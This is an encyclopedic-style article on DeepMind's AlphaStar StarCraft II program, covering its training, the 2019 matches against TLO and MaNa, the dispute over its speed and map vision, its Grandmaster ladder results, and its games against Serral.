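# AlphaStar and the forecasts that AI would beat the best StarCraft II player

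## StarCraft II and the matches against TLO and MaNa

AlphaStar is a computer program that plays the video game StarCraft II. DeepMind, Alphabet's AI company in London, developed it with help from the game's publisher, Blizzard Entertainment. In January 2019, DeepMind unveiled AlphaStar and announced that it had beaten two professional players 5–0 each. Later that year, a revised version reached Grandmaster, the top league of the game's public rankings. DeepMind then stopped competing, and AlphaStar never played a formal match series against the best players in the world. This is awkward for people who study the pace of AI progress, because StarCraft had been a benchmark for years and some of the forecasts asked about beating the best players, which is harder than beating good ones.

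### The game

The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Oriol Vinyals*, an interview with one of the project's leaders, explains StarCraft to newcomers by comparing it with chess. In the usual competitive form, two people play against each other on a board called the map. Unlike in chess, each player starts with hardly any pieces, just a base and a few workers. The workers gather two resources, minerals and gas, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, fighting units, or technology that makes the units better. Once one side has a good enough army, it crosses the map and attacks. Irpan (2019), a machine-learning researcher, summarizes the aim as destroying all of the opponent's buildings, though professionals usually concede well before that.

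Much of the difficulty lies in balancing short-term safety against long-term income. A player who builds a second base early will have more resources later but is easier to defeat in the meantime. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on what the opponent is doing, but a "fog of war" hides everything except the ground near a player's own units and buildings. To learn more, players have to send a unit to scout, and Vinyals points out that a scout can also give information away.

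The game also has no turns. Both players give orders continuously, so playing well takes fast, accurate hands. Players call running the economy "macro" and controlling individual units in a fight "micro". Good micro can let a smaller army beat a larger one, which is why it became so important in the argument about AlphaStar.

Before a game, each player picks one of three races, or factions (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different workers, buildings and armies. According to The Escapist, there are six possible match-ups, and most professionals specialize in one race but must learn to fight all three. A professional who plays one of the other two is playing "off-race" and is usually much weaker.

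### Why StarCraft came after Go

Vinyals had played the original StarCraft seriously as a teenager in Spain, and later worked at Berkeley on a program that played it using hand-written rules such as "if you have more than three units, attack". In the podcast, he recalls describing the program at a meeting in 2014, soon after Google bought DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, liked the idea of a version that learned for itself but thought it was perhaps too early. After DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Blizzard contacted DeepMind to propose the next challenge. The two companies announced a joint project that November.

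DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the first results, describes difficulties that Go had not posed. Go players see the whole board, but a StarCraft player has to guess at most of what matters. A StarCraft game can last up to an hour, and a decision in the first minutes may not bring any benefit until much later. A Go player picks one of at most 361 points, while DeepMind's encoding of StarCraft allows about 10<sup>26</sup> legal actions at an average time-step, because an action specifies which of perhaps hundreds of units should do what, and where. No strategy is best against all others, as in rock-paper-scissors.

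Earlier programs had not come near professional level, even though many of them issued thousands of commands a minute, far more than any person can. Vinyals at first thought that having a neural network make every decision in the full game was probably impossible. The odds improved when Blizzard released a very large set of anonymized human games, which a program could begin by studying.

### How DeepMind trained the first AlphaStar

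The neural network received a list of the visible units and their properties and output a command. DeepMind trained it in two stages.

In the first stage, imitation, the network learned from the recorded games to play roughly as the people in them had. An agent (one trained copy of the network) that had been through only this stage won 95 percent of its games against "Elite", one of StarCraft II's built-in opponents. DeepMind put Elite at around gold level for a human player. Gold is the third-lowest of seven leagues on the ladder, the ranked one-on-one system on Blizzard's game server, Battle.net.

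Imitating human games saved time and also introduced AlphaStar to strategies it was unlikely to discover by trial and error. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the later version of AlphaStar, but its reasoning applies to this one as well. If an agent that is competent with ground units tries aircraft and handles them badly, it loses more often, so trial and error pushes it back to ground units. To discover that aircraft are worth having, it would need to stumble on a sequence of thousands of right decisions. In a simplified test with the later version, the full training recipe earned a rating of 1,540, while an agent trained without any human data reached 149, well below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" opponent.

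In the second stage the agents played each other. The simplest method, pitting an agent against itself, works well for chess and Go but can go in circles in StarCraft. The agent might learn strategy A, then B, which beats A, then C, which beats B but loses to A. DeepMind therefore trained the agents in a league. New agents branched off from existing ones, and the older ones stayed in the pool as frozen opponents, so each learning agent had to do well against a range of past and present rivals. The agents also had different goals. One might have to beat a particular rival, while another had to beat a range of rivals and build many units of a particular type. After each game, reinforcement learning adjusted the network so that choices that had led to wins became more likely.

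The league ran for 14 days, and each agent trained on 16 of Google's machine-learning chips. Agents learned from many thousands of games in parallel, so each experienced up to 200 years of play, or roughly ten million games. Early on, agents tended to use quick, risky attacks. As defences improved, slower strategies with stronger economies replaced them.

At the end, DeepMind computed a Nash distribution, the mixture of agents that is hardest to exploit, rather than simply picking the agent with the best record. In rock-paper-scissors, that mixture is playing each move a third of the time. David Silver, the project's other leader, described the line-up as "the least exploitable set of five agents", according to Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019). A human opponent would therefore face a different agent in each game.

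### The ten games of December 2018

On 3 November 2018, at Blizzard's annual convention, someone asked Vinyals whether people could play against the program that day. The answer was that it was "still a bit early in the research", according to a timeline of the project in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019). The first match against a professional took place less than six weeks later.

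| Date played | Opponent | AlphaStar's view of the map | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2018 | TLO, a Zerg player, playing Protoss | Whole map at once | AlphaStar 5-0 |
| 19 December 2018 | MaNa, a Protoss player | Whole map at once | AlphaStar 5-0 |
| 24 January 2019 (live) | MaNa | One screen at a time | MaNa 1-0 |

Both opponents belonged to the professional team Team Liquid. All eleven games used the same map, Catalyst LE, and the same match-up, Protoss against Protoss, on version 4.6.2 of the game, which Synced calls relatively old. AlphaStar could not yet play anything else. DeepMind said that using a single race cut training time and made its internal results less noisy, and that the same method would work for the other two races.

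AlphaStar first played Dario "TLO" Wünsch and won all five games. TLO had prepared by playing about a hundred games as Protoss. According to Synced, he rated his Protoss play as "not pro level", though probably still in the top percentile of players. DeepMind described him as a Grandmaster-level Protoss player. Both descriptions can be true, because Grandmaster includes the top 200 players in each region, many of whom are not leading professionals. TLO was surprised by AlphaStar's strength and hoped for a rematch as Zerg.

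A week later, AlphaStar played Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, who, unlike TLO, specialises in Protoss. The agents had improved since the TLO match. By Korzekwa's reading of DeepMind's charts, those that played MaNa had won 94 percent of their training games against those that played TLO. AlphaStar again won 5-0.

DeepMind kept the matches secret for more than a month. MaNa later told viewers, in a passage Irpan transcribes, that he and TLO had arrived at the office in Team Liquid clothing and that dismayed project managers had given them DeepMind hoodies to cover it. DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019 in a broadcast from London that consisted mostly of recordings. More than 55,000 people watched it, according to *DeepMind AI thrashes human professionals at video game StarCraft II* (Stokel-Walker, 2019).

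AlphaStar's play in these matches was recognisable but odd. It kept building workers past the point where most professionals stop, which delayed its second base but gave it spare workers when the enemy raided. It relied heavily on Stalkers, early Protoss units that shoot from a distance and can "blink" (jump) a short way. The standard counter to Stalkers is a sturdier unit, the Immortal. MaNa had Immortals in the fourth game, but AlphaStar wore them down with groups of Stalkers that darted in and out of range, and won. Irpan thought such a strategy might work only for a player with superhuman control of individual units. Complaints about AlphaStar's speed and its view of the whole map began during the broadcast.

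The agent changed from game to game, which was a less obvious handicap. In an ordinary series a professional studies the opponent and adjusts, but whatever MaNa learned about one agent's habits in game one might be useless in game two. MaNa said afterwards that the match had shown "how much my gameplay relies on forcing mistakes" and on exploiting human reactions. TLO defended MaNa against people who thought MaNa had played badly. *Have Hope, Humanity* (Newcomb, 2019) quotes TLO's message that it is very difficult to face something that "plays completely different than a human" without previous experience of it.

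### MaNa's live win

The broadcast ended with one live game, for which DeepMind brought a new agent. The ten agents from the December matches had used what DeepMind calls the raw interface, which showed them everything visible on the whole map at once, though the fog of war still hid the rest. The new agent used a camera interface. Like a person, it saw one screen's worth of the map in detail and had to move that view around.

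MaNa won by finding a mistake and making the agent repeat it. He kept threatening the agent's base with a flying transport, and each time the agent brought its whole army of Stalkers home, when a few units would have been enough. This kept the Stalkers from attacking and gave MaNa time to build an army of Immortals, which then broke through. A human professional would have left a few units at home after the first or second raid.

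Korzekwa offers three explanations for why this agent lost when ten others had won. It may have coped badly with the camera, and it did seem less able than its predecessors to handle events on opposite sides of the map. It may have needed more training, since DeepMind had given this prototype only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. Or the December agents may have had the same kind of flaw, and MaNa needed a few games to learn how to exploit it. Korzekwa favours the first two explanations but does not dismiss the third, and one game is not enough to tell which is right. The third would matter most for the comparison with top players, because other professionals would also find a flaw that one of them could find in six games.

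The loss also bears on how reliable DeepMind's internal ratings were. The ladder ranks people by matchmaking rating (MMR), and DeepMind estimated an MMR for its agents too. It put the camera version above 7,000, almost level with the raw version and well above MaNa. A stronger player can lose a single game, but DeepMind based its estimate on games among its own agents, and it's possible that no agent in the league had ever tried MaNa's trick with the transport.

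### Where TLO and MaNa stood

DeepMind called MaNa "one of the world's strongest professional StarCraft players" and among the ten strongest who played Protoss. Stokel-Walker ranked TLO 44th and MaNa 13th in the world. Those numbers appear to come from the table in Liquipedia's *2018 StarCraft II World Championship Series Circuit*, where MaNa is 13th with 1,780 points and TLO shares 42nd place with two others on 400. The table covers only the Circuit, the branch of the championship for players outside South Korea, so it is not a world ranking. South Korea had its own standings and had produced every world champion before 2018.

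Even within the Circuit, 13th place slightly overstates MaNa's strength. Of the 1,780 points, 1,400 came from one tournament, a second place in Austin, Texas. The other 380 would have left MaNa just behind TLO. In *A Weekend for Believing*, a report on that tournament, Mizenhauer treats the run as a fairy tale, since MaNa had arrived as an afterthought and had last been a true contender in 2012. Still, someone who reaches an international final can beat nearly anyone on a good day, and no program had beaten a professional of that kind before. AlphaStar's win over MaNa also settled one question on the forecasting site Metaculus.

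The best player of 2018 was Joona "Serral" Sotala of Finland, a Zerg specialist, who finished the Circuit with 14,090 points to the runner-up's 3,270. In November he became the first non-Korean to win the world final, as Blizzard's *StarCraft II Celebrates a New Champion* (2018) reports. In the last match he beat Stats, whom *Serral wins the 2018 WCS Global Finals* (2018) calls "the best Protoss in the world".

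Serral had met both of AlphaStar's opponents in Austin that year. ENCE's *The Year of Serral*, a review of the season by Serral's own team, reports that he beat TLO in the group stage without dropping a game. MaNa came into the final with a record of nine losses and no wins against Serral, and lost again, 4–2. So the world's best player also produced a lopsided score against these two. One would expect AlphaStar's ten wins from a program stronger than Serral, but also, fairly often, from one somewhat weaker.

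A player who wins 70 percent of games will win five in a row about one time in six, and a player who wins 55 percent will do so about one time in twenty. AlphaStar's five straight wins over MaNa are decent evidence that it was the stronger side under those conditions, but much weaker evidence of how large the gap was. The five wins over TLO add little because he was not playing his main race.

Korzekwa (2020) concludes that the result suggests play at "a broadly high professional level" but does not imply that AlphaStar was in general a stronger player than MaNa. That seems right, in large part because of the match-up. The January program, which DeepMind later called "a preliminary version" in a second post titled *AlphaStar* (October 2019), could play only Protoss against Protoss, one of the six match-ups, and only on one map. Neither Serral, who played Zerg, nor Maru, the Korean Terran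 player who had been joint favourite with him at the world final, could have faced it with his own race. Both would have had to play Protoss, as TLO did.

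## The dispute over AlphaStar's speed and vision, and the Battle.net test

After the January broadcast, viewers argued about whether AlphaStar had outplayed TLO and MaNa or had just controlled its units in ways that nobody can with a mouse and keyboard. DeepMind attributed the wins to better decisions "rather than superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface". Critics thought all three had mattered, as had AlphaStar's precision.

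### The complaints and DeepMind's replies

Critics objected to the raw interface because it spared AlphaStar from deciding where to look. Irpan gives the example of MaNa trying Dark Templars, which are invisible apart from a faint shimmer. As soon as they came within range, AlphaStar began building Observers, which can reveal them. A busy human player can easily miss the shimmer, but AlphaStar's input included an entry for a cloaked Dark Templar and its position.

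DeepMind replied that its agents had "switched context" about 30 times a minute, roughly as often as MaNa or TLO, and that the later camera version had reached almost the same internal rating. Neither point settles the dispute, because the agents may have shifted their attention at a human rate but did so without using any time or actions, while a person needs both to move the camera, and the rating came only from games between agents. DeepMind later published a clearer comparison, using agents trained only to imitate people. They beat the built-in Elite opponent in 96 percent of games without the camera restriction and 87 percent with it.

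DeepMind's announcement acknowledged that AlphaStar's actions "may be more precise" than a professional's. The program specified units and coordinates directly, so it could not misclick. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* cited that remark and argued that superhuman unit control undermines the idea that AlphaStar won by out-thinking people. The article also quotes the AI researcher Vanessa Volz, who raised a separate concern that AlphaStar may have been "out-surprising" the professionals with unfamiliar habits, such as building too many Stalkers.

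The angriest complaints were about speed, which players measure in actions per minute (APM). DeepMind's figures made AlphaStar look slow. It averaged 277 APM, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. TLO's figure is close to meaningless, because his keyboard settings produced many commands that did nothing. More importantly, a whole-game average is a poor measure of speed in the few seconds in which a battle is won. DeepMind had capped AlphaStar at 600 APM over any 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds and 300 over a minute, according to Irpan, but viewers saw it reach 900 and even 1,500.

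Both sets of numbers can be right. DeepMind's caps applied to the agent's own actions, and the game's counter can count one of those as up to three. A cap of 600 APM over 5 seconds also allows 50 actions, and the cap let the agent use most of them within a second or two. Five days after the broadcast, DeepMind added a clarification to its announcement, acknowledging that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

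### The fourth game against MaNa

AlphaStar used these advantages together in the fourth game, when its Stalkers beat MaNa's Immortals. It split the Stalkers into three groups and attacked with all three at once. A damaged Stalker can blink out of range just before it dies, then come back and shoot again.

To copy this, a person would have to move the camera to one of the fights, pick the damaged Stalker out of a crowd, send it to safety, and do the same at the next fight before anything died there. AlphaStar didn't need to move a camera or aim a mouse, and it could save its actions for the moments that mattered. A report on the StarCraft site TL.net, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, compared such flanking and blinking to the play of bots with extremely high APM.

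Irpan agreed that this was unfair but was less bothered by it. Earlier bots had been far faster and much weaker, so speed alone could not explain the result. AlphaStar also had to judge when to advance and when to retreat, and it did so well. Irpan suspected that viewers were angry because DeepMind had presented the program as acting within human limits. DeepMind's statements were each true, but together they implied a fair fight, and viewers then watched AlphaStar do something no human could. Irpan argued that few people would have minded if AlphaStar had openly used thousands of APM throughout.

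### Why raw APM misleads

Korzekwa, writing for AI Impacts, a group that studies progress in AI, made the most careful attempt to measure the speed advantage. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar had a lower average than MaNa (180 APM to 270) and a lower five-second peak (495 to 615). But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won it the game, when nearly every action was useful.

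Even useful human actions can take little effort. Korzekwa looked at ten seconds in which Serral averaged 600 APM. About a third of the actions came from holding down a key to turn a row of larvae into fighting units, which is much easier than making the same number of separate, accurate clicks. Korzekwa also added pointless commands while playing against the built-in opponent, which raised Korzekwa's own average from 50 APM to 130 and made no obvious difference to how well the game went.

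A fairer comparison would look only at combat. Korzekwa reviewed 15 recorded games between professionals, chosen to include players with a reputation for speed. Their five-second peaks were often 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but mostly 200 to 350 in combat. After excluding economic commands and repeated clicks, Korzekwa could not confidently find anyone above 400 to 450 in combat. One player won with a combat peak of 215. AlphaStar never beat MaNa with a combat peak much below 500. It averaged more than 400 APM for five seconds of fighting on 14 occasions, and more than 500 on six.

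Korzekwa lists weaknesses in this analysis. Korzekwa is not an expert player and decided by eye what counted as combat, and the software could place events a few seconds off. But the gap is large, and it fits what viewers saw. Korzekwa concludes that the speed advantage was large enough to substantially influence the match, and that AlphaStar probably won through speed. DeepMind's claim that speed had nothing to do with the wins went well beyond the evidence. It's harder to say how AlphaStar would have done without the advantage, because no one played those games.

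### The new limits

For the next version, DeepMind worked out tighter rules with TLO, who had joined the project as an adviser. AlphaStar now had to use a camera, and it could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. DeepMind explains that one of these "agent actions" can combine selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target, which the game counts as up to three actions. The ceiling therefore works out as follows:

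- 22 actions per 5 seconds × 12 = 264 agent actions a minute
- 264 × 3 = 792 APM on the game's own counter

AlphaStar could hardly sustain 792 APM in practice. It would have to use only the actions that add the most to APM and never move the camera, since a camera move uses up one of the 22 actions but adds nothing to APM. Korzekwa looked at some replays from the summer of 2019 that players had shared and found peaks of at most 380 APM, which did not occur in combat.

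If DeepMind counted agent actions the same way both times, the limit over a full minute changed little, from 300 to 264. The limit over five seconds fell from 50 actions to 22, the change critics had wanted. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Vinyals says there were also limits over longer periods.

Vinyals and colleagues compare AlphaStar's speed with that of human players using effective actions per minute, which excludes commands that have no effect. As Protoss, AlphaStar averaged 187 and peaked at 587, while its human counterparts averaged 165 and peaked at 1,814. For all three races, its averages were slightly higher than the human ones and its peaks were far lower. This measure is better than raw APM, but it still has the problem Korzekwa found with Serral's burst, because holding down a key to produce a dozen units counts as a dozen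 effective actions.

DeepMind's tests suggest that the tighter cap did not make AlphaStar much weaker. The researchers varied the cap in the simplified test, which used one map, only Protoss and a fixed set of test opponents. The full training recipe had earned a rating of 1,540 in that test. Halving the cap lowered it by 4 points, and cutting the cap to a quarter lowered the rating by 121. Removing the cap also lowered the rating, to 1,392. The researchers suggest that an agent without a cap spends its training refining unit control instead of learning a wider range of strategies. TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that before the limits, the agents would often favour a single unit and end the game with one perfectly executed attack, and that their play became more varied soon after the limits came in. None of the test opponents was human, so the experiment can't show how a slower AlphaStar would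 have fared against MaNa.

### What advantages remained

AlphaStar still received lists of numbers instead of looking at a screen. According to the Nature paper, these included things that people have to remember or work out, such as the armour upgrades of a visible enemy unit, how soon it could fire again, and which units stood hidden behind others. For enemy units in sight of its army but outside the camera view, AlphaStar received the type, owner and position.

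AlphaStar could also select any set of its units anywhere on the map. People use less flexible "control groups", which are sets of units assigned to a key in advance. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar could not act outside its camera view, but according to the paper, only certain actions, such as placing a building, needed the camera. AlphaStar could aim at points elsewhere on the map more accurately than a person can.

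Some of the differences put AlphaStar at a disadvantage. Inside the camera view, it aimed less accurately than a person. Vinyals estimated that its aim was accurate to within about half the width of a medium-sized unit. It took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw, and it had to decide in advance when to look next. The wait averaged 370 milliseconds but could last several seconds, so AlphaStar might not respond to a surprise in the meantime. Vinyals and colleagues say that the agent did not seem to exploit its extra abilities, because it had learned its habits from human games. They also point out that there is no universally accepted standard of fairness for such matches. However, the worst of the January complaints no longer applied.

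### The anonymous test on Battle.net

On 10 July 2019, DeepMind and Blizzard announced that AlphaStar would play on the European ladder. Players could choose whether to take part, and most did, but they would not know when they were facing the program. AlphaStar received no information about who its opponents were, and the usual matchmaking system chose them. The games took place on four of the seven maps then in use, because Blizzard had changed the selection a few weeks earlier and DeepMind did not retrain the program.

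DeepMind trained a new league from scratch for 44 days, with separate agents for Protoss, Terran and Zerg. Some agents in the league, called exploiters, had the sole job of finding weaknesses in the others. DeepMind then tested three stages of training in 360 games:

- **AlphaStar Supervised**, which had only imitated human games, played 30 games with each race and placed above 84 percent of players.
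- **AlphaStar Mid**, after 27 days in the league, played 60 games with each race and placed in the top 0.5 percent.
- **AlphaStar Final**, after all 44 days, played 30 games with each race.

Players began to identify AlphaStar's anonymous accounts about 50 games into the second stage, when they noticed three that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Replays then showed actions that would be very hard for a person. Korzekwa describes how Lowko, a Dutch player who streams games online, beat a strange opponent that dropped workers into his base to attack his units. When he watched the replay, he saw that the opponent had used no control groups, which is almost unheard of at that level.

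DeepMind stopped the second stage while AlphaStar's rating was still climbing. For the final stage, it spread the games over several accounts. No single account had a full record, so DeepMind calculated the ratings itself, using Blizzard's formula for the probability that a player with one rating beats a player with another. It checked the method on TLO's last 200 ladder games and got a rating of 6,334, compared with his official 6,336.

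AlphaStar Final won 61 of its 90 games:

| AlphaStar's race | Wins | MMR | Ranked above | Players ahead of it in Europe (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% | 60 |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% | 130 |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% | 220 |

All three ratings were at Grandmaster level. The last column shows the percentages applied to the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. By Blizzard's formula, a rating has a standard error of at least 130 points after 30 games. The Protoss agent was probably the strongest, but the order of the other two could easily be due to chance.

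### How far this was from the top ten

DeepMind's headline figure was that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of active players. The other 0.2 percent of the 90,000 players still amounts to 180 people. The figure covers only Europe, so it leaves out players on the Korean server.

Percentiles also make the best players look closer in skill than they are. On the European ladder, a player rated 5,835 ranked above 99.76 percent of players, and one rated 6,500 ranked above 99.96 percent. By Blizzard's formula, the higher-rated player would win nearly nine in ten games between them.

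TLO is a more useful comparison. His rating of 6,336 was higher than those of all three agents, although he had finished 2018 well outside the top ten. The formula would give him a 54 percent chance of beating the Protoss agent, 69 percent against the Terran agent and 81 percent against the Zerg agent. The difference between his rating and the Protoss agent's is well within the margin of error, so the two may have been equally good. But a program about as good as TLO would still be much weaker than Serral, who had beaten TLO easily the year before.

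AlphaStar might also have done worse in a formal match than its ratings imply. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that anonymous single games do not measure how well it would hold up against someone who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses. A professional preparing for a series would study mistakes like those Korzekwa saw in ladder replays, where the agents walled themselves into their own base, crowded their units into a dangerous bottleneck, and stuck with a plan that was plainly failing. A reader commenting on Korzekwa's article likened these mistakes to the play of the agent that lost to MaNa in January, which had chased his flying transport with three units that cannot shoot at aircraft when it could have built one that can.

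### The verdicts

TLO wrote of the new version in a statement for the Nature paper, "Overall, it feels very fair." He added that AlphaStar's control was excellent but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve. He also noticed that it now missed things when he attacked in several places at once. TLO was a co-author who had helped set the limits, so he was not neutral, but he had also lost to the January version and could compare the two. MaNa, who had also advised DeepMind, thought the new restrictions made for compelling games and said he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

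Researchers outside the project disagreed about how strong AlphaStar was. Jon Dodge of Oregon State University told Scientific American that he had not expected AI "to essentially be superhuman in this domain so quickly". David Churchill of Memorial University of Newfoundland, who had reviewed the paper for Nature, called it the strongest program yet for any StarCraft game but "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". He thought AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

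Churchill's verdict fits the ladder results better, because dozens of people on one server still had higher ratings than AlphaStar. "Superhuman" is fair if AlphaStar is compared with nearly everyone who plays the game. TLO's remarks don't contradict Churchill's, since a program can play fairly and still lose to the best players. DeepMind nevertheless considered its benchmark met and said it had completed the StarCraft II challenge.

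## The end of AlphaStar's competitive play, and StarCraft programs since

DeepMind published AlphaStar's ladder results on 30 October 2019. Two days later, Blizzard opened BlizzCon, its annual convention in Anaheim, California, where AlphaStar was one of the attractions. Serral, the 2018 world champion and one of the best players in the world, was among those who played it there, but only in five informal games.

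### The games against Serral

At BlizzCon 2019, Blizzard put computers in the arcade so that visitors could try to beat AlphaStar. Mamiit's *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* describes a version with the same limits as in the ladder test. Most visitors stood little chance. They queued "to get walloped", according to *Take That, Humans!*, a newsletter item from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI.

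Upcomer's *Dark wins the StarCraft II WCS Global Finals at BlizzCon 2019* reports that Serral, the defending champion, lost his semifinal to Reynor, who then lost the final to Dark. Serral was no longer the reigning champion by the end of the weekend, though he was still one of the few strongest players.

The score of his games against AlphaStar comes from the forum LessWrong. A former follower of professional StarCraft had posted a critical essay there, *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019), whose title refers to reinforcement learning and artificial general intelligence. In an update below the essay, its author reported that AlphaStar had won 4–1 and described the games:

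| AlphaStar's race | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss (3 games) | AlphaStar 3–0 | A strong economy and excellent unit control, though in one game AlphaStar lost an entire army and barely won with a last attack |
| Zerg (1 game) | AlphaStar 1–0 | A polished early attack that only just succeeded |
| Terran (1 game) | Serral 1–0 | AlphaStar kept building units suited to an early fight and had no answer to Serral's late-game army |

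In the Protoss games, AlphaStar controlled several Disruptors at once. These units launch slow explosive charges that the player has to steer, and steering more than one during a battle is extremely hard. But AlphaStar also left gaps between its buildings, and Serral's units ran through them and killed workers. In the Zerg game, the essay's author thought Serral had seen the attack coming, became overconfident, and could easily have held it off by playing more safely.

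Another forum member replied that the score was a bit misleading, because being the world champion has little to do with being good at playing against AI. He or she pointed to a streamer who had beaten AlphaStar 7–3 at the same event. Like Serral, the streamer had played without warming up and without his own equipment, which matters because professionals rely on years of practice with a familiar keyboard and mouse. By the end he had more or less worked AlphaStar out, and the forum member guessed that he would win at least 90 percent of another hundred games.

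Serral may also have played AlphaStar before the convention. In a 2019 TL.net discussion, *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races*, someone recalled a game that Serral had won as Zerg against AlphaStar's Terran, and said a YouTube channel had shown it with commentary. If that is right, Serral beat the Terran agent twice.

### What a 4–1 score is worth

The score is only weak evidence that AlphaStar was a stronger player than Serral on the day. If the two were equally good, AlphaStar would win at least four of five games in 6 of the 32 equally likely outcomes, or about 19 percent of the time. It would do this well about 9 percent of the time if its chance of winning each game was 40 percent, and about 53 percent of the time if that chance was 70 percent.

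The streamer's result is about equally weak evidence, because a player exactly as good as AlphaStar would win at least seven games out of ten about 17 percent of the time. Still, the two scores fit the forum member's view that playing people well and playing AlphaStar well are different skills. They fit less well with the idea that AlphaStar was clearly better than Serral, because it should then have beaten most streamers too. Players may also get better against AlphaStar quickly with practice. The streamer had twice as many games as Serral in which to learn, and MaNa lost five games to AlphaStar before finding a trick that worked in the sixth, although that was against a different agent.

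The ladder results are another reason for caution. Another commenter calculated from the replays that AlphaStar had won about 55 percent of its games against Grandmasters. At that level, it would probably have lost most games to Serral, who was much stronger than a typical Grandmaster. The essay's author thought the program at BlizzCon was newer and more polished. That could explain part of the difference, but so could luck, the borrowed equipment, and the choice of races. AlphaStar played three of the five games as Protoss, its best race on the ladder, and the author suspected that DeepMind had chosen this deliberately.

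Playing Zerg may have helped Serral, though. The essay had argued that AlphaStar was weakest against human Zerg players because of how DeepMind had trained it. The league's Zerg agents had settled on early attacks, so its Terran and Protoss agents rarely practised against a Zerg player who survived into the late game. AlphaStar's loss as Terran at BlizzCon seems to fit this explanation well. Its three wins as Protoss are harder to reconcile with it, although one was close.

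The games suggest that AlphaStar could beat Serral, especially as Protoss and when he had not prepared. They are weak evidence of how a proper match would go, since Serral would have studied replays, used his own equipment and had time to adapt. Two weeks after the convention, Irpan (2019), in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, wrote that AlphaStar had won and lost games against professionals and had come nowhere near going 50–0. Irpan understood the rough consensus to be that AlphaStar had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game but could win anyway because its mechanics were so good.

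### What DeepMind said about stopping

DeepMind does not appear to have formally announced AlphaStar's retirement, but the BBC's *DeepMind AI achieves Grandmaster status at Starcraft 2*, published alongside the ladder results, quoted David Silver as saying that the lab "may rest at this point" instead of trying to bring AlphaStar to the level of the very best players. In the same article, DeepMind acknowledged that about 50 to 100 people on Battle.net still outperformed AlphaStar. Scientific American reported that week that DeepMind considered the StarCraft II challenge complete.

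Silver made the remark before BlizzCon, so the games against Serral can't have prompted it. The remark was also tentative, and in its post that day DeepMind announced neither an end to the project nor another match. It said only that it hoped the techniques would help with research in "real-world domains". DeepMind does not seem to have explained its reasons more fully since.

The least flattering guess came from the LessWrong essay, whose author suspected that DeepMind had realised it would need another breakthrough to repeat its success at Go, and had decided to "throw in the towel" while appearing to claim victory. The author withdrew this as wrong after hearing about the Serral games. But the games only show that AlphaStar was closer to the top than the author had believed. DeepMind could still have thought the remaining gap was too hard to close or not worth the effort, and we can't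 tell which from the 4–1 score.

Others have suggested that cost was the reason. Blizzard regularly changes StarCraft II's units and maps, so a program has to be retrained to keep up. Silver's comments to Rock Paper Shotgun count somewhat against this explanation. He did not think the project's total cost would come to "a shocking number", and believed a university could probably reproduce the results if it used its resources well. However, he was talking about the cost of reaching Grandmaster, and beating Serral reliably might have cost far more.

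A third possibility is that DeepMind had learned most of what it wanted to. Silver told the BBC that the lab saw StarCraft as "a benchmark domain to understand the science of AI", so the methods may have mattered more to it than the last few places in the rankings. He did mention one open question, which was how to build an "AlphaStar Zero" that could learn the game without human data. But Joshua "RiSky" Hayward, then the top player in the UK, said that DeepMind had needed more time for AlphaStar to come up with its own innovations and that it would be a bit disappointing if the project ended there.

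### Would more training have been enough?

Whether DeepMind needed a breakthrough depends on why AlphaStar made its mistakes. The LessWrong essay blamed a lack of causal reasoning. A good player thinks, "If I do this, my opponent can do that, so I should do something else." In the league, an agent whose plan had a weakness instead lost games to agents that exploited it, and training then favoured a different plan. This can produce the same behaviour, but only for situations that come up in training. The author argued that DeepMind would have needed more computing power than even it could afford to cover as many strategies as people explore.

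The essay's best example is a game in which AlphaStar, playing Terran, trapped its own new units behind its factories. Terran buildings can fly, so AlphaStar could have freed the units by moving one. Instead it destroyed a building, then began rebuilding it in the same place before the units could get out. Raza "RazerBlader" Sekha, one of the professionals the BBC interviewed, described a similar failure to adapt. When an opponent built an army of only aircraft, AlphaStar "didn't really know how to respond" and lost.

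One reader disputed the diagnosis in the comments. DeepMind's Go network plays at a professional level even without searching through possible moves, including in positions that never came up in its training. The reader saw no difference in principle between strategy in Go and in StarCraft, and thought StarCraft probably just needed a much larger network. AlphaStar's mistakes are compatible with both views. Someone would have had to train a much larger AlphaStar to see whether the mistakes went away.

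Vinyals and TLO discussed one of these weaknesses, scouting, on the Pylon Show, a StarCraft talk show. According to a viewer's summary in the same thread, they showed AlphaStar checking whether an opponent had built a Lair, a building that gives Zerg players access to stronger units. This corrected a common claim that AlphaStar never scouted for buildings. But they said it was worse at scouting than at other parts of the game, which made some of its strategies less effective.

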